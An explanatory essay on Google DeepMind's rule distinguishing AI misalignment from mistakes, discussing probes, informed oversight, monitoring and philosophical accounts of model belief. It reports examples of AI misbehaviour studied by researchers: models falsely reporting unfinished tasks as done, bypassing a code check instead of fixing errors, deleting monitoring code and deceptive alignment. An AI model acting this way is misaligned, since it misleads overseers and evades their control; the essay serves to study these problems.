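# The knowledge-based line between AI misalignment and AI mistakes

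## What is Google DeepMind's rule and what is it for?

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a rule for classifying the harms that AI systems cause. A harm counts as misalignment if the system knowingly acted against its developer's intent. It counts as a mistake if the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. Two power cuts caused by AI systems can therefore look identical from outside but be classified differently, depending on what each system knew.

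Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the rule in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research agenda of more than a hundred pages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They consider a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The agenda covers severe harm, meaning incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity. A fatal self-driving car crash doesn't count as severe, since human drivers cause fatal crashes regularly. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly does, and they leave society to settle the cases in between. They intend the sorting rule to apply more widely than the rest of the agenda, to harms from AI in general.

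### Language models, training and probes

Most of the cases that test the rule involve large language models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as models that learn from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. They are neural networks, which are large sets of simple connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using examples, until the outputs improve.

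Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, usually comes after the model has learned from text. The developer scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns whatever raised the score, which is not always what the developer intended.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers its units pass to one another as it processes text, change with every input. Researchers can record activations and look for information in them. For example, to test whether activations differ between true and false sentences, they record the activations produced by sentences they already know to be true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also correctly sorts sentences it was not trained on, the activations carried information about whether the sentences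 were true, although this alone does not prove that the model used it.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is the easiest evidence to read, but it may leave out things that led to the answer. An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Software around the model connects it to the tools and feeds the results back.

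### The four risk areas

Shah and colleagues sort the ways in which AI could cause harm into four areas, each with its own main driver.

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
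| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact and harm results, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

If a hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure, that is misuse. A structural risk might be that humans gradually lose control as AI systems take over more political and economic responsibilities.

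In the paper's short definition, misalignment occurs when the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". The paper's example is an AI system that gives confident answers that stand up to scrutiny from its human overseers, even though it knows they are wrong. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, and people lose power.

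The same outage would be misalignment if the agent had the maintenance report, understood it, and loaded the line anyway, knowing that its developer would object. In this case the agent knows both that the line will burn out and that the developer does not want this. On a natural reading of the definition of a mistake, a system that lacks either piece of knowledge has made a mistake. Shah and colleagues add in a footnote that they use "know" in a very expansive sense, and they give a more precise definition later in the paper.

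Definitions of misalignment don't usually depend on what the system knew. Without mentioning knowledge, Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against people's intentions, values or norms, and use the separate term "malfunction" for any failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Google DeepMind's own announcement of the paper also differs from it. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call the third area "accidents" and say that misalignment occurs when a system pursues a goal different from human intentions. In their example, an AI system asked to book cinema tickets hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. This is misalignment under the announcement's wording because of the system's goal, but under the paper's rule one would still have to ask whether the system knew that the hack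 was harmful and unwelcome.

### Why the areas follow the remedy

Shah and colleagues use the four areas to group harms that call for similar remedies. They therefore sort harms by features more abstract than subject, above all by which actor, if any, has bad intent. A subject heading such as "cyberattacks" would cover both a criminal using a helpful model and a model that attacks on its own, and a developer would have to deal with those two problems in different ways.

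The important difference between misalignment and mistakes is whether the AI is an adversary. An agent that overloads power lines out of ignorance will likely do so in a realistic simulation too, where engineers can find and fix the fault. An agent that works against its developer may behave well for as long as a test lasts, so testing provides much weaker evidence about this agent than about the first.

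"Adversary" is a strong word for a company to use of its own product. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a paper on the "car as an adversary" and explaining, when pressed, that its cars might decide to run people over (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The comparison shows how odd the claim would be in any other industry. It also shows how much the short definition depends on the word "knowingly", since engineers can decide how to make the next car safer without settling what the last one knew.

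Shah and colleagues write that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and they expect many real cases to be mixtures. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would involve both misalignment and misuse. For mixed cases, they mainly advise applying the remedies from each area involved.

### What a developer does about misalignment

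Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the goal its developers intend, which requires someone to tell good outputs from bad ones. This gets hard once a model outperforms the people who check it, so the researchers want AI to help with the checking. Two copies of a model might look for flaws in each other's work and explain them to a human judge, who could then mark down an error they would otherwise have missed. Developers would train the model on these judgements and extend the training to the kinds of situation in which it still goes wrong.

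The second line of defense is designed for the case where the first has failed. The developer treats the model like an untrusted insider at a company. It restricts what the model can access, logs what it does, and monitors its outputs. A monitor that uses little compute reads everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that uses more.

Knowledge matters most to the first line. If overseers knew everything the system knew when it produced a plan, and always used that knowledge to judge the plan correctly, they could rule out misalignment. For example, they could ask the system for the main side effects of its plan. It would either answer honestly or decide to hide them, and in principle the overseers could find that decision inside the model. A mistake involves no hidden knowledge for them to find. The grid agent in the original example has no information about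 the worn line, so questioning it will not produce any.

### The case for setting mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues discuss mistakes for about two pages, then leave them out of scope. Their main reason is that standard safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI mistakes. They concede that such harm is rare partly because the bar for "severe" is high. They add that where attackers are a concern, defences that can stop an attacker should also stop a mistake.

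Mistakes also arise from a lack of ability or information, and the industry is already working hard on both. One AI system suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, because it took a sarcastic remark for serious advice. A medical system that sees only digital records may make a poor decision because the clinicians passed on the key fact by word of mouth. The paper names four remedies:

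- Make the systems more capable.
- Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes. The leaders of the United States and China, for example, have affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Use "shields", which check that an action is safe before it takes effect in the physical world. Engineers used one, among other measures, for an AI system that cooled data centres.
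- Deploy in stages, and raise the stakes only as testing finds problems and engineers fix them, as developers of self-driving cars do.

Shah and colleagues think severe harm from an AI mistake is most plausible in scientific research and military use. In research, a system might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life. If scientists had not already warned about mirror life, an AI system might have created it without knowing it was dangerous. In military use, the stakes are extreme, and competition may push a country to deploy a system despite the risks.

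The argument relies mainly on the comparison with human error, which is an expectation, since the authors give no figures on how often AI systems make mistakes or how bad these are. They also say that the potential harm grows as agents act more in the world, and that the precautions will work only as long as people keep applying them to AI. Ranking mistakes below misalignment does not mean that the authors expect misalignment to cause a disaster. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, said in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely.

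Putting a harm in the wrong area could lead developers to choose a remedy that makes things worse. The clearest example is the first remedy on the list, improving capability. It helps a system that burned out a power line because it lacked information, but it could make a misaligned system more dangerous. Shah and colleagues count improving capability among the three factors behind deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want and deliberately disempowers people to reach it.

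To count as a mistake, a harm must also meet conditions beyond the system's ignorance. The outputs that cause it must form a fairly short sequence, so that the social and technical context stays roughly constant while the system produces them. Harm that builds up slowly, leaving plenty of time for someone to intervene, falls under structural risks. The user also must not have requested or intended the harm. If a criminal gets a model to write part of a cyberattack without the model knowing what it is for, that is misuse.

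### Christiano's earlier distinction

The idea that a well-meaning system can still do damage is older than the paper. In the post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned system in this sense might still buy apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. It might also fail to foresee a bad side effect, or foresee the effect but not realise that the operator would think it bad. Either of these last two gaps in knowledge can make a harm a mistake under Google DeepMind's rule. However, Christiano's definition covers only a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he used the more specific name "intent alignment". Google DeepMind's rule replaces motive with knowledge, and the operator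 with the developer. The change from motive to knowledge matters more, because Shah and colleagues count even a learned "instinctive" bias as misalignment, and a system with such a bias need not be trying to do anything its developer would oppose. Christiano admitted that it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. It is also unclear how to apply "know", and the more precise definition is an attempt to deal with this.

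## What does the paper's more precise definition say?

In Section 4.2 of the paper, Shah and colleagues replace the word "knowingly" with a condition about causes. They call an AI system's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons that the system designers would not endorse". To apply this definition, an investigator has to find the cause of the harmful output, work out whether it was intrinsic, and judge whether the designers would accept it as a reason for producing that output.

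An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process, or both. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. If the harm depends on a fact about the outside world that nobody gave the system, the harm counts as a mistake.

A factor can be intrinsic even if the system can't describe it. For example, a language model might be unable to put the factor into words even though researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's activations. Shah and colleagues count such a factor as intrinsic and say that the system "knows" about it in this sense. The definition therefore requires the system to know the reason for its output, but not to know anything about the harm.

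Some intrinsic reasons are incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a reward for the wrong behaviour. Others are flaws in the model's cognition, such as false beliefs or unwanted goals, that don't come from incorrect inputs. These can arise, for instance, because the training method favours certain solutions. According to the paper, the two kinds can be hard to separate.

### Where the two definitions disagree

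The short definition is meant to give the same results as the more precise one. In footnote 3, Shah and colleagues say they chose its wording for simplicity and brevity, and that "knowingly" covers more than it seems to. It includes cases where the model has learned an "instinctive" bias, and cases where training taught the model to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good, as in the paper's insider-trading and city-planning scenarios. It also includes harm that the model doesn't try to hide.

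Few people would guess this from the word "knowingly". People are usually unaware of their instinctive biases, and someone who sincerely thinks an action is good does not think of it as harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), described the four areas as a "taxonomy of fault", in which the AI misbehaves on purpose in misalignment and by accident in mistakes. This fairly summarizes the short definition as most people would read it, but it leaves out the instinctive biases.

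On an ordinary reading, the short definition depends on whether the system was aware that it would cause harm its developer did not want, while the precise definition depends on where the cause of the output lay. The precise definition also considers whether the designers would endorse the reason behind the outcome, rather than whether the developer intended it. The table sorts four cases by both definitions.

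| | Precise definition: an intrinsic cause that the designers would not endorse | Precise definition: an extrinsic cause, or one that the designers would endorse |
|---|---|---|
| **Short definition: the system knew it would cause unwanted harm** | Misalignment under both. A grid agent has the maintenance report and overloads the line anyway. | Misalignment under the short definition only. An assistant answers truthfully, as its designers trained it to, knowing that the answer will hurt this user in a way they did not intend. |
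| **Short definition: the system did not know** | Misalignment under the precise definition only. A loan model marks down applicants from a minority group. | Mistake under both. An assistant jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. |

Cases like the hypothetical truthful assistant are probably rare. If a system knows that harm will follow and goes ahead, its disregard for the harm is usually one of the causes, and designers would seldom endorse that disregard. Most of the disagreement is therefore over the many harms that the precise definition counts as misalignment but an ordinary reader would call mistakes.

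### The funeral joke and the biased loan decision

The paper's example of an extrinsic reason is a joke that would normally be funny but is in poor taste because the user is at a funeral, which the system was never told. Nothing in the model explains the harm, so an engineer who examined every activation would find only a reasonable attempt at humour.

The loan example is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues note that algorithms that help lenders assess applications have often rejected minority applicants disproportionately. The intrinsic cause they suggest is a part of the model that changes its evaluation based on protected characteristics, such as race. A simple scoring model may contain no information about fairness or what its developer wants, so its bias is a mistake on an ordinary reading of the short definition. But the bias is misalignment under the precise definition, because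 its cause is inside the model and the designers would not endorse it.

Researchers could check for this cause by training a probe to predict an applicant's group from the model's activations. If the probe worked, they would change only that information and see whether the decision changed.

Language models that write out their reasoning can show a similar gap between what drives a decision and what they report. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions. It used a statistical test, corrected for the number of concepts tried, to find concepts that shifted the models' yes-or-no decisions, and discarded any that a model mentioned in its chain of thought. Some biases remained in the hiring task. This supports the idea that a model's own account can omit a factor that affects its decisions. It doesn't establish that the model was unable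 to mention the factor, which is the situation Shah and colleagues describe, or that it had any information about the harm.

A biased loan model seems to fit the label "misalignment" only in part. The main driver of misalignment is supposed to be that the AI is an adversary, but this model would show the same bias in a test as in use, so ordinary testing should catch it. Shah and colleagues partly allow for this by listing the model among the cases without a long-term goal, which they consider easier to identify and address. The remedy does look like one for misalignment, because the developer would have to change what the model learns. Making the model more capable might not help, since a more capable model could get better at inferring an applicant's group from details such as an address.

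### Glue on pizza

Shah and colleagues count the advice to put glue on pizza as a mistake. It came from AI Overviews, the answers that a language model writes and that Google began showing above its usual search links in 2024.

The system did have access to the sarcastic remark, however. Google's *AI Overviews* (2024), a company post about the episode, explains that the language model works together with Google's ranking system and shows only information backed by top web results. It attributes the glue advice to sarcastic or "troll-y" content from discussion forums. 9to5Google reported that the comment was about ten years old and came from Reddit. In the funeral example, nobody had told the system the crucial fact, but here a human reader could have seen from the comment itself that it was a joke.

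Under the precise definition, whether the answer was a mistake or misalignment depends on what was in the model's activations. If nothing in them distinguished this joke from sincere advice, no probe could have detected the sarcasm. The system could not have predicted it, and the harm was a mistake. But the activations may have contained some sign of sarcasm, or the information that glue is not food, without either affecting the answer. In that case, the system had the relevant information but answered as it did because it tended to repeat what the search returned. The designers would be unlikely to endorse that reason, so the definition, read literally, would classify the answer as misalignment. Shah and colleagues classify it as a mistake without discussing what a probe would find.

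Google's response fits their label better. The company limited the use of satire and humour, restricted user-generated content in answers where it could mislead, and improved its detection of nonsensical queries. These measures mostly control which queries and web pages the model works with, which makes sense if the system is gullible rather than hostile. They did not fully work, since 9to5Google later found AI Overviews recommending glue again, this time based on articles about the original blunder. A lack of information explains the repeat even less well, because those articles described how the advice had gone viral as an error.

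### Is a lack of ability an intrinsic reason?

The glue case is an example of a wider problem. Shah and colleagues write that mistakes happen because of a lack of capabilities or information. Missing information is clearly extrinsic, as at the funeral. But a missing capability is a fact about the system that results from training, and no designer would endorse it as a reason for causing harm. Taken literally, the precise definition would classify most harm from incompetence as misalignment and leave only missing information as a source of mistakes.

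The best defence relies on the requirement that the system could predict the factor. A probe could find a bias because the model contains it, but it could not find an inability, which is only the lack of something. On this view, a model that cannot detect sarcasm at all makes a mistake when it repeats a joke as advice.

This works less well when the model has learned something false. Suppose a medical text in the training data misprints the dose of a drug, and a model repeats the wrong dose to a doctor. The model contains the wrong number, and a probe could probably read it. The error came from bad training data, which is on the paper's list of intrinsic reasons, and the designers would not endorse the output. All the conditions for misalignment seem to hold, yet the model has no information that the dose is wrong, and almost anyone would call this a mistake. The definition needs a further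 condition to exclude such cases, for example that the system also contains information showing that the output is wrong or unwelcome. That condition would bring the definition much closer to the ordinary meaning of "knowingly", and would probably exclude the simple loan model as well.

Another approach is to classify harms by remedy, counting a harm as a mistake if a more capable or better-informed system would not have caused it. This suits the purpose of the four areas, but it requires a prediction about a different system, which can be difficult even for people who work closely with the models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes one researcher's experience using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large, hard-to-check tasks. Opus 4.5 in particular often left out parts of a task and reported that it had finished. When asked whether it had completed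 the full instructions, it typically replied immediately that it had not.

The researcher calls this misalignment, but suspects that it comes from "subconscious" drives and heuristics rather than intentional sabotage. The researcher also admits that in many of the examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability, and estimates a roughly 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year. Even if it is, the remedy test won't show how much of the problem was alignment and how much was capability, because the improvement could come from better rewards instead of greater ability.

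The precise definition handles this case well. The model quickly admitted the omission, which suggests that the information about the unfinished work was available to it. The researcher mainly suspects poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, which would be an incorrect input. If both inferences are right, the false reports are misalignment, and nobody has to establish whether the model was in any sense aware of the omission as it wrote them.

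### Informed oversight

Shah and colleagues use "knowledge" in a broad sense because of the remedy they have in mind, which they call informed oversight. Under informed oversight, overseers know everything the system knew and judge its outputs correctly.

The biased loan model shows why "everything" has to include more than the system can report. A language model might turn down an applicant because of race but give low income as the reason. An overseer who has only this explanation might approve the decision. To catch the bias, the overseer would also need to know the heuristics that training built into the model. Shah and colleagues compare these to a person's unconscious biases, which affect the person's actions even though the person may be unable to describe them.

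With knowledge defined this broadly, the principle follows almost directly from the definition of misalignment. A misaligned output has a cause in the system or its training that the designers would reject. Overseers with complete knowledge would see that cause and, if they judged correctly, would reject the output. Under a narrower definition, this argument would fail for any factor the system could not put into words.

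The argument has a small gap, because the precise definition also covers causes in the training process. A faulty reward may leave no trace in the finished model that an overseer could recognise, so the overseers might have to inspect the training too. The practical obstacles are much larger. Shah and colleagues say they don't know whether informed oversight will be effective. They say current methods could be largely sufficient, effective oversight of a superhuman system could be impossible, or the truth could lie somewhere in between.

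Informed oversight also clarifies why the paper separates mistakes from misalignment. The paper argues that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for a given input, but ruling out mistakes requires examining the setting in which the system operates. Even complete knowledge of the model would not reveal that the user is at a funeral, or that a compound the model has designed will have destructive properties nobody foresaw. This is probably the strongest argument for the precise definition, because the definition divides harms by where an engineer should look for the cause.

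The more precise definition also makes it harder to defend calling the glue advice a "mistake". Informed oversight would have prevented the advice, because an overseer who saw the Reddit comment next to the proposed answer would have needed only information available to the system to recognise the joke and reject the answer.

### The 2026 restatement

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a post on model forensics, the study of why models take harmful actions, restates the rule in narrower terms. The post says it follows the terminology of Shah and colleagues, and Rohin Shah contributed most of one passage. It classes a bad action as misalignment if the system "knew it violated user intent" and proceeded anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

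The post's purpose helps explain the change. Suppose an AI company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the software respond faster, the company can use a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. A model acting on an instinctive bias would not look for ways around safeguards. For a company choosing between these responses, the broad sense of knowledge would group too many different cases together.

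Under the restated rule, a system is misaligned only if it has information about what the user wants and about how its action conflicts with that. The simple loan model has neither, so its bias counts as a mistake. A system that believes its harmful plan is good could still be misaligned if it knows the user would object.

In one case from the same research, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to set up an automatic check that runs before new code enters a project. The project already contained many errors, so the check blocked the model's own work. In 13% of runs, the model went against its instructions by finding a way around the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this real laziness but finds no substantial evidence of misalignment.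 In the accompanying paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), the researchers found no sign that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but weaknesses in their tests limited their confidence.

Under the precise definition, the same laziness would count as misalignment if the shortcuts caused harm, because it is a disposition in the model that its designers would presumably not endorse. It does not fit the restated definition of a mistake very well, since the model took the shortcut intentionally. But a model can act intentionally without knowing that the user would object, and the restated definitions do not clearly cover this case.

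The required mental state also varies within the research. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a misaligned model in one place as having "intentionally caused harm", and *Model Incrimination* is about finding "malign intent". Both are stricter requirements than knowing about a violation, since an agent that skips a tedious step may know that its user would be annoyed without aiming to harm them.

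The other change is from the developer's intent to the user's, although the post is inconsistent about this. Its opening and its test of whether Kimi K2 Thinking was misaligned both still refer to the developer's intent. The difference rarely matters when a company's own engineers use its coding agent. It matters more in an experiment by Aditya and Gerson, part of an earlier 2026 project advised by two people who co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper. They asked Kimi K2.5 to make a company's funding email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that its main client was using its product to surveil ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model disclosed concerns to the investors, and in some of these its reasoning acknowledged that this conflicted with the task.

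If disclosing the concerns was a bad action, it counts as misalignment under the restated rule, since the model knowingly went against the user. Under the original rule, whether it counts depends on what Moonshot AI wants its models to do in that situation. The reverse problem arises when a user wants help with something the developer has forbidden, because a model that helps is doing what the user intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the choice open, referring to the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. This covers every case, but two investigators could use it to reach opposite conclusions about the same email.

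The narrower rule also assumes that there is a single answer to whether the system knew. In a passage that comes mostly from Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a model may be "split-brained", with one circuit driving a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. This case is straightforward under the precise definition, because the cause and the judgement are both inside the system. Someone applying the narrower rule would first have to decide whether information in one part of a model counts as something the model knows.

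## What does it take for a language model to know something?

Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it, so the debate about language models is mainly about belief. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, even in people, and an investigator would look for different evidence about a model depending on which account they accepted.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent runs a command that deletes a large folder called "old-copies". The folder held the user's only backup. Earlier in the session, the agent had opened a settings file showing that the user had switched off online backup a year before. Under the short definition, the deletion was misalignment only if the agent knew that it was destroying the only backup and that its developer would object.

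### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever best explains and predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, have a related view and define a belief by the pattern of behaviour that goes with it.

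Unlike apples, people pass the interpretationist test. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that language models can pass it too. Its reason is that models sometimes use new names to refer to things, and this is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them than by describing their machinery.

An interpretationist would change the agent's situation and see what the agent does. For example, they would check whether it deletes the folder more readily if the settings file shows a working online backup, and whether it copies the folder somewhere safe if the user mentions that the laptop is failing.

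A single deletion can't show what an agent knew, because actions depend on desires as well as beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. An agent that doesn't know about the backup and an agent that knows but doesn't care will run the same command, and Google DeepMind's rule has to separate these two cases. The investigator needs a situation in which the agent's concern for the user has less effect on what it does. For example, they could rerun the session up to the deletion and ask the agent to list every file that exists in only one place.

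### Belief as something inside the model

According to representational accounts, a model believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for such a state. Each condition is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call that state a belief.

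| Condition | What it requires | A test in the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Compare it with the facts for folders whose backup status is plain from the session |
| Coherence | It agrees across rewordings and logically related sentences | Compare "this is the only copy" with "no other copy exists" |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | Apply the same method to databases, or to facts about cities |
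| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Alter the state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match |

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they thought models offered little behaviour to interpret. In 2024, they wrote that language models simply output probabilities for the next word and had no robust way to affect the world. This reason has since weakened, because an agent that deletes folders gives researchers much more behaviour to interpret. Their other reason still holds. Researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, but they have no such access to a brain.

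Researchers usually read a model's beliefs with a probe. To build one for the backup case, they would collect many sessions, half of them ending with the deletion of an only copy, and record the model's activations just before each command as a list of numbers, *h*. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to a constant, giving a score *s = w·h + b*, then converts the score into a probability, *p = 1/(1 + e^−s)*. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is high for the only copies and low for the rest. The researchers then test the probe on sessions they held back from training. The probe receives only the activations, not the text of the session.

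A probe can pass this test by detecting the wrong thing. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve, so the probes had learned to detect something other than truth. A backup probe might similarly learn to detect folders with "copies" in their names.

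Even a probe that detects the right thing may find information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. As a model processes text, it carries information forward from earlier words because some of it may help with later predictions. For example, the activations might retain the fact that online backup is off in case the user asks about the settings, while the decision to delete a folder depends only on its size and name. Training rewards a probe for sorting sessions correctly, whether or not the model uses the same information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) therefore follows Herrmann and Levinstein in requiring that a belief cause behaviour appropriate to its content.

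Researchers can test whether an agent uses a piece of information by changing its activations so that the probe reads "another copy exists", then letting the agent continue. If an agent that was about to warn the user now deletes the folder without comment, it was using the information. But if it deletes the folder either way, it may not have been using the information, or it may have known and not cared. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this difficulty, noting that true beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems, which will behave quite differently. The investigator would have to look for effects elsewhere, such as in what the agent tells the user afterwards.

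Williams and colleagues add that a system can represent a proposition without believing it, for example by intending that it be true. An agent whose activations represent "this is the only backup" might only be considering the possibility, and a probe trained on labelled sessions wouldn't necessarily distinguish that from belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) combine the two approaches in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, looking for both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. This is more demanding than either approach alone, but it suits the backup case. It would exclude information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, as well as a habit of sparing folders with certain names without the relevant internal representation.

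### The view that models have no beliefs

Deflationists treat talk of a model's knowledge as shorthand. Murray Shanahan, in a 2022 paper that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argued that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was shaped to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Training models to predict sequences could likewise have led them to track the truth in some areas. This reply shows only that models might have beliefs.

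DeVilling (2025, *The Polite Liar*) denies that models have beliefs or intentions but accepts that they have "knowledge-like functional states". We can then judge a model's statements by whether it had grounds for them. If the agent told the user, without checking, that a second copy existed, DeVilling would call the statement unjustified but would not call the agent a liar. He attributes such unjustified statements to training on human ratings, which he argues reward confidence and fluency over accuracy.

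If deflationists are right, no model ever literally knows that it is causing harm, so nothing counts as misalignment under the short definition. Developers would still have to distinguish an agent that avoids safeguards from one that misread a file, and the rule would need a word other than "knowingly" to do that.

The precise definition largely avoids this problem. It assumes a representational account with weak conditions, under which a probe could in principle find the cause of the output in the activations. These conditions resemble accuracy and use, but do not include coherence or uniformity. If the agent deletes any folder with "old" in its name, the deletion is misalignment for the same reason as the loan model's bias, even if the agent had no belief about backups. DeVilling could accept this result, since it requires only functional states. The short definition and the 2026 restatement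 require more than that.

### A test of whether models act on beliefs

Smolin and Wilder tested whether belief, in the interpretationist sense, is a useful way to describe language models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result.

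For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about the same unknown fact. Three asked how likely it was, in different formats. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in matched sets. In one set, they might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, tell it that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer it a bet on the disease that gained 2 points if right and lost 1 if wrong. Someone who maximises the expected result would switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three.

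Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. The probability a model states should be *z* on average, with some noise, and its chance of saying yes to decision *j* should rise with *z*:

*logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)*, with *β_j* above zero.

Here *logit(p)* is the logarithm of *p/(1 − p)*, and *α_j* and *β_j* describe how the model handles that question in general. Smolin and Wilder fixed *α_j* and *β_j* using other cases, then inferred *z* for a new case from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. No single number could do this if the model's answers were inconsistent with one another.

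The predictions worked well for the most capable models. They scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on how often they put cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models did much worse, and often required a higher probability when a decision was presented as a bet. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

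This is good evidence that capable models have something like degrees of belief when someone asks them about a specific unknown. The design also avoids much of the problem with desires, because most of the decision prompts state what is at stake. But every question directed the model to the unknown fact and told it to reason before answering. Nobody asks the agent on the full disk how likely it is that the folder is the only backup. An agent might answer all 16 versions of that question consistently and still never consider it while clearing the disk. Smolin and Wilder suggest testing tasks beyond single decisions.

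### Training a model to report what it believes

If models have beliefs, the simplest way to find out what they believe would be to train them to report it honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a diagram of variables linked by cause and effect, and an agent's beliefs as its own version of that diagram. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful.

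The proof makes some generous assumptions. The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, questions refer to those variables unambiguously, and the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. The agent is also "robustly capable", meaning it acts optimally for its goal however conditions change. The developers reward answers that their evaluator judges correct, but the evaluator can't observe everything.

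If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will end up giving the answers the evaluator would accept, even when the agent believes otherwise. This theorem covers settings where the agent's answer affects only its reward, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that changes the disk it reports on.

The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. An agent that says what it believes then earns the same reward in training as one that says what the evaluator would believe. If the training method doesn't favor some capable agents over others that score equally well, it may produce either one. Suppose developers train the disk agent to report whether it has destroyed anything irreplaceable, and correctly check every answer against the logs. Later, it deletes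 a backup that the logs don't record. An honest agent would admit the loss, while one that had learned to match the evaluator would say that nothing was lost.

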